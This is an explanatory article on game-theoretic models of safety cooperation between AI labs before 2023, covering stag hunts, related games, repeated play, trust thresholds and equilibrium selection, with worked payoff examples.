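# Cooperation between AI labs as a stag hunt: mutual assurance on safety before 2023

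## What a stag hunt is, and how it was applied to AI labs

Between 2014 and 2022, some researchers and lab leaders claimed that a company developing artificial intelligence would accept slower, more careful work if it were confident that its rivals would too. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, or assurance game. Each player does best by cooperating if the others do, and by not cooperating otherwise.

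OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short post by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, gives one of the plainest versions of the claim. They wrote that developers cooperate by taking appropriate safety precautions while they continue to compete, and that developers are more likely to take these precautions if they expect their competitors to do the same. They worried that a company might prefer that all developers compete with safe products, but think it could not do so itself because a less careful competitor would reach the market first.

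### From Rousseau's hunters to the modern game

The name comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Some men set out to hunt a deer, and each knows that he must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed. When a hare runs within reach of one of them, he chases it and cares very little that his companions lose the deer. Rousseau was describing early humans, who he thought could see little beyond their immediate interests. His hunter leaves because he is short-sighted, not because he distrusts the other men.

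In the modern game, the only difficulty is the hunters' suspicion of each other, and game theorists had to simplify Rousseau's story considerably to isolate it. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) lists what Rousseau left open: how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed even if everyone stays put, and whether two of the hunters might decide to chase the hare. The modern version settles these questions by assumption. Two hunters each choose stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. A hunter can catch a hare alone but not a stag, and a share of a stag is worth more than a hare. Skyrms gives a hare the value 3 whatever the other hunter does, a successful stag hunt 4 for each hunter, and a lone attempt at the stag 0. Even a perfectly far-sighted hunter may choose the hare because he doubts his partner.

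The same structure occurs outside hunting. Skyrms finds it in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where the worst outcome for either man is to row while the other sits idle. The game is also called an assurance game, after a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen.

### Two labs and four outcomes

In the AI version, two labs, A and B, replace the hunters as the *players*, the parties whose choices decide the outcome. Each lab has two possible *actions*. It can take precautions, meaning safety work, testing or delay that sacrifices speed or money, or it can race, meaning it cuts precautions to develop faster. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting revenue, reputation, being first, and whatever else the people who run the lab care about, which may well include harm to the public. The numbers below are only illustrative. Lab A's payoff comes first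 in each cell.

| | Lab B takes precautions | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A takes precautions** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs differ slightly from Skyrms's. In his version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Here, a racing lab gets 3 against a careful rival but 2 against another racer, because it gains more of a lead over the careful one. Similarly, a man hunting hare may do better if the other hunts stag, because nobody then competes with him for the hare. Skyrms still counts the game as a stag hunt as long as this effect is small.

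A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff given the other player's action. Lab A can find its own by reading down each column. If B takes precautions, A gets 4 by taking them too and 3 by racing, so its best response is to take precautions. If B races, A gets 0 by taking precautions and 2 by racing, so its best response is to race. B faces the same payoffs, so its best responses are the same.

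An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Finding the equilibria means checking each cell:

- Both labs take precautions. A lab that switched to racing would fall from 4 to 3, so neither has a reason to move. This is an equilibrium.
- Both labs race. A lab that switched to precautions by itself would fall from 2 to 0. Again neither has a reason to move, and this is an equilibrium too.
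- A takes precautions and B races. A could go from 0 to 2 by racing, and B could go from 3 to 4 by taking precautions. Both have a reason to move, so this is not an equilibrium.
- A races and B takes precautions. This is the previous case with the labs exchanged.

That leaves two equilibria (and a third if the labs may choose at random, with the right odds). Both labs prefer the first, but their preference isn't enough to bring it about. If both are already racing, a lab that stops alone drops to a payoff of 0, so it can rationally keep racing while sincerely wishing that neither did. Players need a measure of trust to reach the better outcome, as Skyrms puts it, and the payoffs determine how much they need.

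The game is a stag hunt only if the 4 is larger than the 3. If racing against a careful rival gave a lab 5, the lab would do better by racing no matter what the other did, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

For two racing labs to become two careful ones, each has to change its belief about what the other will do. Skyrms observes that this kind of game theory does not explain what could lead a player to change that belief. The pledges and trust-building signals that people proposed before 2023 were attempts to change it.

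### Precaution and racing in practice

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say a careful lab would test a system's safety and security during development and study its likely effects on society before release. It would also be willing to delay a release until it had established that the system posed no risk to the public, and to drop a research project that did not meet a high bar of safety.

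All of this requires the lab to pay for data, testing and research. The lab may also end up with a worse product, as when a maker of self-driving cars limits their speed, or with no product, as when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. And it may lose the advantages of being first, such as keeping customers who find switching a nuisance, or getting early access to scarce researchers and hardware. Askell and colleagues concede that this last loss is uncertain, because late entrants do better than pioneers in some markets. Their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

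OpenAI illustrated racing with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company deploys an image recognition model at scale after limited in-house testing, because it fears losing a niche to a competitor. The second shows that a company can race and still pass every test a regulator has set. The company wants to put partly autonomous software on drones, and the software's failure rate satisfies the regulator. But the company knows that the feature meant to explain the software's decisions gives misleading explanations, intended more to reassure than to clarify. Regulators lack the expertise to notice, other companies do much the same, and the practice continues until there is a catastrophe.

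*To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of an AI race, reduces the choice to a few quantities. Safe developers have a cost *c*, greater than zero, and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and advance at speed *s*, greater than 1, but they risk a setback, and that risk rises in proportion to how often they violate the precautions. The 4 and the 3 in the two-lab table are therefore assumptions, because a high enough *s* or a low enough risk of a setback could reverse their order.

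In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing safety and security concerns, and the largest version came out about nine months after the first. A small number of research partners had access to study it. Askell and colleagues call this an experiment in responsible publication, and they mention that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington took a similar approach to their Grover models. GPT-2 shows that a lab would sometimes accept a delay as a precaution. It is weaker evidence for an assurance game, since OpenAI did not make the delay conditional on anything its rivals did.

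Askell and colleagues define cooperation narrowly. Companies cooperate if they keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and they can still compete as hard as they like in research and products. The paper and the post both point to the nuclear power industry, which set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to evaluate plants and share what it found. The parallel is imperfect because American electricity companies at the time mostly held regional monopolies, so a careful company had little business to lose to a careless one. Askell and colleagues add that the institute may owe its relative success to a government regulator that could impose meaningful sanctions.

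The 2019 paper calls the labs' situation a collective action problem, not a stag hunt. In a collective action problem, all would gain if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. In the paper's account, a race to the bottom on safety has a single equilibrium, the bad one. The stag hunt appears only in footnotes, mainly as an easier problem than the Prisoner's Dilemma. But another footnote loosens the definition of a collective action problem. The stricter definition it starts from requires that each party gain by not cooperating *whatever* the others do, while the looser one requires only that each gain given what it expects the others to do. Two distrustful labs in the table above fit the looser definition, because each expects the other to race and so does better by racing too. The paper's own payoff table has letters instead of numbers, and they could describe either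 a stag hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. The stag hunt is therefore a fair interpretation of the paper's argument, especially of its remark about confidence in competitors.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that any table of this kind leaves out a lot. Precaution comes in degrees. A company may neglect safety because it failed to foresee the consequences, without deciding to race. Its rivals may also be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement, which matters a great deal if their own precautions depend on its compliance.

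### The labs, and why 2023 is the dividing line

Four labs come up most often. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and had belonged to Google since 2014. Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, opened its own AI research lab in 2013. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in backing. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told Congress in 2018 that it had three arms, for capabilities, safety and policy, and that its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 VentureBeat was calling OpenAI a "capped-profit company", a form that limits what investors can earn, and in July of that year Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Microsoft was a large investor and partner but never owned OpenAI as Google owned DeepMind. Anthropic was founded in 2021 by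 people who had left OpenAI, including Jack Clark, who wrote the 2019 post with two others. No larger technology company owned it. These arrangements complicate the two-player picture, because a decision to delay might rest with the lab or with the company that funded it.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people who wrote about mutual assurance between AI labs were mostly writing about a race they expected to get worse. In February 2023, Microsoft and Google announced competing chatbots within a day of each other. By July, the White House was collecting safety commitments from the leading companies, so a lab's confidence in its rivals could now come from a government as well as from the rivals themselves. The years before 2023 are therefore a better test of the older idea that labs might assure one another. The worry about a race has lasted, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's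 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers who think that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no single lab can risk starting it alone.

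## How the stag hunt differs from the games it is confused with

Two labs may both cut precautions because they are in a stag hunt and distrust each other, because they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where trust would make no difference, or because they both prefer a world in which everyone races. Their behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right. The remedy depends on how each lab ranks the four possible outcomes.

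Game theorists usually give the four payoffs letters. *R*, the reward, is what each lab gets when both take precautions. *T*, the temptation, is what a lab gets by racing against a careful rival. *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both race, and *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a careful lab gets when its rival races. In the running example these are 4, 3, 2 and 0. The names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma and suit the other games less well. In a stag hunt, the temptation "is no longer much of a temptation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The entry defines a stag hunt as a game in which *R* is the highest of the four payoffs and *S* the lowest, so *T* and *P* can come in either order.

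### Changing one payoff at a time

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, gets from one game to another by altering a single payoff. The same exercise works on the two labs, starting each time from 4, 3, 2 and 0:

- Raise *T* from 3 to 5. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma already mentioned, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual precaution to mutual racing.
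- Lower *P* from 2 to −1. Two racing labs now do so much damage that either would rather be careful alone than add to it. Each does better by taking precautions whatever the other does, which is Harmony.
- Lower *R* from 4 to 1. Both labs now prefer mutual racing to mutual precaution, perhaps because they think the precautions are useless. This is Deadlock.

Raising *T* to 5 and lowering *P* to −1 turns the stag hunt into Chicken. Each lab then does best by racing while the other holds back, and worst if both race. In *From Tragedy to Win-win*, a paper on shared resources such as pastures and fisheries, Bruns (2018) maps how changes in the ranking of outcomes turn one of these games into another. On his map, Chicken is two steps from the stag hunt, through either the Prisoner's Dilemma or Harmony (which he calls Concord).

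| Game | *R*: both careful | *T*: racing against a careful rival | *P*: both race | *S*: careful against a racer | Order | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* | Confidence in the other lab |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | Enforcement |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* | A bargain over who yields |
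| Deadlock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | *T* > *P* > *R* > *S* | A change of interests |
| Harmony | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | *R* > *T* > *S* > *P* | None |

Any payoff order in which *R* exceeds *T* and *S* exceeds *P* counts as Harmony, so the order shown is only one of several.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on how advanced AI systems might fail to cooperate, defines *greed* as *T* − *R* and *fear* as *P* − *S*. Greed is what a lab gains by racing when its rival is careful, and fear is the loss it avoids by racing when its rival races. These two quantities distinguish most of the games in the table. In the stag hunt above, greed is −1 and fear is 2, so a lab has only a defensive reason to race. Both are positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma (1 and 2), only greed is positive in Chicken, and neither is positive in Harmony. Deadlock also has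 positive greed and fear, but unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, *R* is lower than *P*. Clifton counts a game as a social dilemma only if *R* exceeds *P* and at least one of greed and fear is positive, which excludes Deadlock and Harmony.

Skyrms gives a more everyday version by varying Hume's rowing boat. In Harmony, two men sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. Either would row alone if he had to, and if one rows, the other wants to row as well to get home faster. In the stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each, so a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each man has his own pair of oars again, but there is no dinner and both are very tired. They would rather get home than camp on the shore, yet each prefers not to row whatever the other does.

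### What would help in each game

In a stag hunt, a lab that is sure its rival will take precautions will take them too, without anyone forcing it, because it gets 4 if it does and 3 if it doesn't. For the same reason, it helps if one lab can go first. If lab A takes precautions where lab B can see them, B does better by following. A can work this out in advance, so it has good reason to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that rational players should have no difficulty reaching the better outcome when they move in turn. This assumes that B can see what A has done and that A knows B's payoffs.

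In a Prisoner's Dilemma, lab A can't secure cooperation by taking precautions first. Lab B would see the precautions and race anyway, because it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by taking precautions too. A foresees this, so it also races. David Hume described two farmers in this position, whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens later won't help his neighbour today because he expects no help in return tomorrow, and both lose their harvests.

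More confidence in each other would not make the farmers or the labs cooperate, since a lab in a Prisoner's Dilemma gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will be careful. Somebody has to change the payoffs, usually by punishing racing. Suppose a regulator fines every lab that races. A fine of 1.5 cuts *T* from 5 to 3.5 and *P* from 2 to 0.5, which makes the game a stag hunt. With these numbers, any fine between 1 and 2 does the same, because it removes the greed but not the fear. Bruns points out that sanctions can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, and that the players then still face an assurance problem. Two labs that distrust each other would both go on racing and pay the fine. A fine of 3 cuts *T* to 2 and *P* to −1, which makes the game Harmony.

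This is also why Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt the easier problem. They argue that any adjustment that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some adjustments that solve a stag hunt would solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassurance, for example, would not solve a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Chicken, reassurance can do harm. The game takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It has two equilibria in which the players make definite choices. In both, one lab races while the other takes precautions, and each lab prefers to be the one racing. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will take precautions. Precaution gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, since it gets 4 if B is careful and 0 if B races. Racing gives it 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1. Precaution is better only when *p* is below one half,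 so if B convinces A that it will be careful, A races. In footnotes, Askell and colleagues exempt games of this kind from their general claim that trust helps cooperation.

If neither lab knows which of them will yield, both may race and crash. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each player chooses at random. With these payoffs, each lab in that equilibrium takes precautions half the time, so both race in a quarter of cases. Each lab can try to avoid yielding by committing itself first, like a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might rush into such commitments. Two labs in Chicken therefore need to bargain over which of them slows down, and probably over what it gets in return.

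In deadlock, both sides prefer conflict to cooperation, so they have nothing to bargain over. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. Conflict between them is then inevitable, and talk of cooperation is meaningless. Treaties and inspectors can't help two labs that would both rather race. Somebody would have to change the labs' preferences, for instance by convincing them that the precautions work.

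In Harmony, the players need no agreement. Oye's example is a government of committed free-traders, who think open borders are best for their own country whatever other countries do. A world of such governments would have free trade without negotiating it. Oye notes that this view is more common among academic economists than trade officials.

Oye also passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner. Just as medical students learn to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats, someone who sees conflict should consider Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a shared interest, and someone who sees cooperation should consider Harmony before asking how they overcame temptation. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international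 conflicts that scholars had used them to explain. The warning applies to labs as well. A lab that delays a release may have been better off delaying it whatever its rivals did, in which case we can't infer from the delay whether it trusted them.

The labs may also have different payoffs. Bruns's map includes games in which each player has the ranking of a different game, and some of them bear directly on mutual assurance. If lab A has the stag-hunt payoffs and lab B has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, B races whatever A does, so A's best response is to race too. A would join a careful rival, but no amount of reassurance should change its mind, because it is right to suspect that B will race. If B has the payoffs of Harmony instead, B will be careful in any case, and A only needs to find this out. With A in the Prisoner's Dilemma and B in Chicken, A races and B gives way, which leaves A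 with 5 and B with 0. In the first two cases, A could look much the same from the outside while it waits to see what B does.

### A simulated stag hunt that turns out to be Harmony

It is easy to confuse a stag hunt with Harmony, as an early application of these games to AI shows. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, an undergraduate essay published in the Yale Review of International Studies in June 2018, Ehrik Aldana asks which game the United States and China would be in if they had to decide whether to develop AI under a shared safety regime. The essay received an honourable mention in the 2018 Acheson Prize.

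Aldana sorts the possibilities into the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Deadlock and the stag hunt. Harmony is not on his list. His useful step is to build the payoffs out of things one could in principle estimate. Each actor has a benefit *b* from a good AI, a harm *h* from a bad one, and a share *d* of whatever benefits the regime produces. It also has beliefs about how likely the regime, its own project and the other's project are to produce a beneficial AI or a harmful one. From these come two quantities:

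- The regime's value to an actor is the regime's chance of a beneficial AI times *b* times *d*, minus its chance of a harmful AI times *h*.
- The value of the actor's own project is that project's chance of a beneficial AI times *b*, minus its chance of a harmful AI times *h*.

If both actors cooperate, each gets the regime's value. If only one defects, it gets the regime's value plus the value of its own covert project, while the other gets the regime's value minus the expected harm from that project. If both defect, each gets the value of its own project minus the expected harm from the other's.

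For his simulated stag hunt Aldana sets *b* at 7 and *h* at 17 for both actors. Both think that the regime has a 0.9 chance of producing a beneficial AI and a 0.1 chance of a harmful one. Actor A gets 30% of the regime's benefits and actor B gets 70%. A gives its own project even odds of turning out well or badly, and gives B's project a 0.3 chance of harm. B agrees about its own project, rating it 0.7 for benefit and 0.3 for harm, but puts the chance of harm from A's at 0.6. The regime is then worth 0.9 × 7 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 17 = 0.19 to A, and A's own project is worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 17 = −5. The other payoffs follow in the same way, with A's first in each cell:

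| | Actor B cooperates | Actor B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor A cooperates** | 0.19, 2.71 | −4.91, 2.51 |
| **Actor A defects** | −4.81, −7.49 | −10.1, −10.4 |

Checking for a stag hunt takes four comparisons:

- If B cooperates, A gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting.
- If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting.
- If A cooperates, B gets 2.71 by cooperating and 2.51 by defecting.
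- If A defects, B gets −7.49 by cooperating and −10.4 by defecting.

A and B each do better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so this game is Harmony. In a stag hunt, each would do better by defecting when the other defects, but here the payoffs for a lone cooperator (−4.91 and −7.49) are too high for that. If both were −11, the matrix would be a stag hunt. Aldana's simulations of the other three games do have the structure he gives them.

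The error lies in Aldana's formulas, not just in the numbers he chose. In them, an actor that cooperates alone keeps its full share of the regime's value, and the other's project harms it whether or not it cooperates. Defecting therefore changes an actor's payoff by the value of its own project if the other cooperates, and by the value of its own project minus the value of the regime if the other defects. In a stag hunt, the first change must be negative and the second positive. The project's value would have to be negative but greater than the regime's, which means the regime's value would have to be negative too. So the formulas cannot produce a stag hunt when the regime has positive value to both actors, as Aldana wanted.

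He also writes that cooperating is the dominant strategy in a stag hunt, meaning the better choice whatever the other player does. But in his own general table for the game, which ranks outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), a player facing a defector gets 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating.

Treating cooperation as the dominant strategy hides the need for assurance. If it were dominant, each state would be careful once it understood its own interests, without a summit or an inspector. In a stag hunt, two states can understand the danger perfectly and still race, because neither is sure what the other will do. Aldana recommends that states in a stag hunt negotiate and persuade their rivals of their peaceful intent, for example through a leader who publicly acknowledges the danger. This is sensible advice for a real stag hunt, but it would be pointless in the game he simulated. He also assumes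 that the actors have perfect information about each other's preferences and behaviour, which leaves little room for the suspicion that such persuasion is meant to remove.

He also suggests changing the game by convincing the public or the elite that AI could be catastrophic, since he expects stag hunts where the perceived harm is much greater than the perceived benefit. Whether this works depends on which outcomes people come to fear. Two labs in the Prisoner's Dilemma above are in a stag hunt if they learn that racing is dangerous even against a careful rival, so that *T* falls below 4 while *P* stays above 0. If they conclude only that a race between them would be a disaster, *P* falls to −1 while *T* stays at 5, and they are in Chicken, where each has a strong reason to want the other to stop.

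### How repetition turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt

In the games described so far, each lab chooses only once. Real labs train and release one system after another, and a lab that stops cooperating this year may be worse off for it next year. If labs value the future enough, this repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt.

Suppose the labs repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with smaller payoffs, in which *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are 4, 3, 1 and 0. A *discount factor* of 0.5 means that a payoff in the next round counts half as much as the same payoff now, either because the lab is impatient or because there is only an even chance of another round. At the start, each lab picks one of two plans. It can cooperate until betrayed, taking precautions until the other lab races and then racing for ever, or it can always defect.

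- If both cooperate until betrayed, each gets 3 in every round. The total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which comes to 6.
- A lab that always defects against one that cooperates until betrayed gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The later rounds add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 1, so the total is 5.
- If both always defect, each gets 1 in every round, for a total of 2.
- A lab that cooperates until betrayed against one that always defects gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 1.

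| | Lab B cooperates until betrayed | Lab B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A cooperates until betrayed** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Lab A always defects** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The new payoffs, 6, 5, 2 and 1, are ranked as in a stag hunt, so each lab does best by matching the other's plan. Cooperating until betrayed yields 6 rather than 5 against a lab that does the same, and always defecting yields 2 rather than 1 against a lab that always defects.

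The repeated game is a stag hunt only when the discount factor is greater than (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*), because a lab that betrays gains *T* − *R* in the current round and loses *R* − *P* in every later one. Here the threshold is 1/3. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table of five games, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, happens to have the same threshold. Skyrms gives a similar example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 0.6 chance of another round. The repeated game then has payoffs of 7.5, 7, 5 and 4, so it is also a stag hunt. He notes that it would remain a Prisoner's Dilemma if the chance were below 0.5.

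Repeating the prisoner's dilemma removes greed as a reason to defect, but not fear. However patient the labs are, always defecting is still the best reply to a lab that always defects, because a lab that is careful in the first round gets *S* instead of *P* and gains nothing later. Skyrms concludes that players who weigh later rounds have only exchanged the prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, in which they still need to trust each other.

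The derivation allows just two plans, but real players have many more. They can forgive a betrayal, retaliate for one round and then stop, or settle on an unequal arrangement in which one lab regularly delays longer than the other. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that repeated games typically have several equilibria and that different players prefer different ones. Even if repetition gets labs out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may therefore still have to bargain over which equilibrium to settle on, much as they would in Chicken. A lab also can't retaliate unless it notices that its rival has raced, and it is hard to see from outside when a company skips a precaution.

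All of this fails if the race ends after one decisive round. With no next round, the discount factor is zero, the payoffs return to the original 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each lab does better by racing. Adding many ordinary rounds before the decisive one makes little difference if everyone knows which round is last. Both labs will race in the last round whatever happened earlier, so neither can lose future cooperation by racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In theory, then, cooperation never begins. People don't follow the theory so strictly, and the textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* cites work finding that they cooperate more when they are unsure how cooperative the other player is.

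The decisive round also doesn't have to be certain, or even the last. At a discount factor of 0.5, a lab that betrays its rival gives up future cooperation worth 3 and gets future racing worth 1, so the most it can lose is 2. A single round in which betrayal was worth more than 5, instead of the usual 4, would therefore tempt it. The obvious candidate is a round in which a lab might build a system that puts it permanently ahead, since its rival could then be unable to retaliate. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game played once, which would give developers less incentive to cooperate. But in 2019 they considered the case for a definite finishing line speculative, and thought the labs might instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead.

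Labs whose payoffs in a single round form a stag hunt are less exposed. In the running example, a lab that expects its rival to be careful in the final round still gets 4 by being careful too and 3 by racing, so it prefers to be careful even without the threat of later punishment. If AI development does end in one decisive round, mutual assurance depends on labs having payoffs like these in that round.

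## How confident a lab must be that the others will join

Even a lab with stag-hunt payoffs is seldom certain whether its rival will take precautions. The *trust threshold* is the lowest probability of the rival cooperating that makes cooperating the lab's better choice, and it depends only on the four payoffs.

### Deriving the threshold

Askell and colleagues write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the payoffs *R*, *S*, *T* and *P*. In the running example, a lab gets 4 if both labs are careful (*a*), 0 if it alone is careful (*b*), 3 if it alone races (*c*) and 2 if both race (*d*).

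Let *p* be the probability, in lab A's estimation, that lab B will take precautions. Precaution then has an expected payoff of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and racing has one of *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Precaution is the better choice if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

which rearranges to

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

The left side is what A gains by being careful when B is careful too, multiplied by the chance of that. The right side is what A loses by being careful when B races, multiplied by the chance of *that*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

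*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

In the running example, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. A lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful expects 2.4 from precaution and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it believes its rival will probably be careful. In Skyrms's version, where a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, the threshold rises to 3/4.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *a* − *c* to *d* − *b*. If every payoff were a hundred times larger, it would still be 2/3, so higher stakes don't by themselves require more confidence. But if taking precautions alone would ruin the company, making *b* −10 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 12/13, or about 92%. Askell and colleagues assume that the payoffs already include each company's attitude to risk, so a risk-averse company needs no extra margin.

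### Five factors that make cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the same inequality. High trust raises *p*, and the other four change the payoffs. In the running example, changing any one payoff by one point in favor of cooperation lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

| Factor | What changes | In the example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A lab is more confident that the other will be careful | *p* rises | Still 2/3 |
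| Shared upside | Mutual precaution is worth more | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | 2 / (2 + 2) = 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Racing against a careful rival is worth less | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | 2 / (2 + 2) = 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth less | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 |

Askell and colleagues appear to have swapped *b* and *c* in a footnote restating the factors. Read literally, the footnote implies that a lab would be more willing to take precautions the more it could gain by racing alone. Their main text and inequality both support the directions in the table.

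Ordinary commercial and legal pressures can change several of these factors at once. If customers pay more for safe products, *a* and *b* rise, and if they pay less for unsafe ones, *c* and *d* fall. Fines and liability also lower *c* and *d*. Askell and colleagues expect a close contest between frontrunners to have the opposite effect, because a lab gains more by racing when a small lead would put it first.

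After the first point, it matters which of the four payoffs changes. A second point on *a* or *c* lowers the threshold only to 2/5, while a second point on *b* or *d* lowers it to zero. With *b* at 2, for example, a careful lab does no worse than a racing one even if its rival races, so it doesn't need to trust its rival. If fear is the obstacle, insuring a careful lab against being overtaken can therefore achieve more than making mutual precaution more attractive.

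Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If both labs know that a regulator will fine labs that race, each needs less confidence that the other will be careful, and has more reason to be confident. Askell and colleagues describe similar virtuous and vicious cycles, in which a company that visibly raises or lowers its trust in another should see the other do the same. They suggest that some forgiveness is useful, because otherwise a single mistake or misreading could start a vicious cycle.

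The formula treats B's choice as independent of A's. Askell and colleagues note that if A moves first and B can see what it does, A should consider how likely B is to be careful if A is careful, and how likely B is to race if A races. Suppose B is certain to race if A does. A then gets 2 by racing, while taking precautions has an expected payoff of 4 times the probability that B follows. The confidence A needs that B will follow falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because A can no longer get 3 by racing against a careful rival.

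### Why the worse equilibrium can be the safer bet

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium. Mutual precaution meets this standard, since it gives each lab a payoff of 4 and mutual racing gives each lab 2.

The other standard is *risk dominance*. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which each player takes the action that is better when the other is equally likely to choose either action. At those odds, a lab expects 2 from precaution and 2.5 from racing, so mutual racing is risk-dominant. The two standards conflict in every symmetric stag hunt whose threshold is above one half.

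Harsanyi and Selten at first thought that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium over the risk-dominant one when the two differed. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the criterion. Both labs can see that mutual precaution is better, but a lab with a threshold of 2/3 has reason to take precautions only if it thinks the other lab is at least 2/3 likely to take them too.

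*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) gives a reason to use risk dominance that doesn't assume each lab treats its rival's choice as a coin toss. That assumption may seem arbitrary, since labs know a good deal about each other. In a *global game*, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. The paper proves that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink towards zero, players who rule out every choice that could not be rational are left with the risk-dominant one.

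An example about two investors in lecture notes from MIT applies equally well to two labs. Suppose racing is worth 0 to a lab whatever its rival does, while precaution is worth *v* if the rival is careful too and *v* − 1 if the rival races. Whatever the other does, each lab should race if *v* is below 0 and be careful if *v* is above 1. Between those values, the labs are in a stag hunt with a threshold of 1 − *v*. When *v* is 1/3, the threshold is 2/3, the same as in the running example.

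Now suppose that each lab has only an estimate of *v*, and that A's estimate is just above 0. A can't tell whether B's estimate is higher or lower than its own, so there is about an even chance that it is lower. If it is lower, it is probably below 0, so B will race. Precaution is worth almost nothing to A even if B joins, so A races as well. B can work this out, so B should also race if its own estimate is slightly higher than A's, and then A should race at a slightly higher estimate still. The same steps apply at higher and higher estimates up to 1/2, where an even chance of a careful rival makes the two actions equally good. A lab should therefore race if its estimate is below 1/2. Similar reasoning, starting at 1 and working down, implies that a lab should take precautions if its estimate is above 1/2.

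If *v* is 1/3, both labs therefore race, although each is almost certain that they would both be better off taking precautions. The odds are even because a lab at the margin can't tell whether its rival is slightly more or slightly less optimistic than it is. The assumption of noisy payoffs fits AI labs well, since they have never known exactly how much their precautions are worth. The model also assumes that labs follow a long chain of reasoning about each other's reasoning, which is less realistic.

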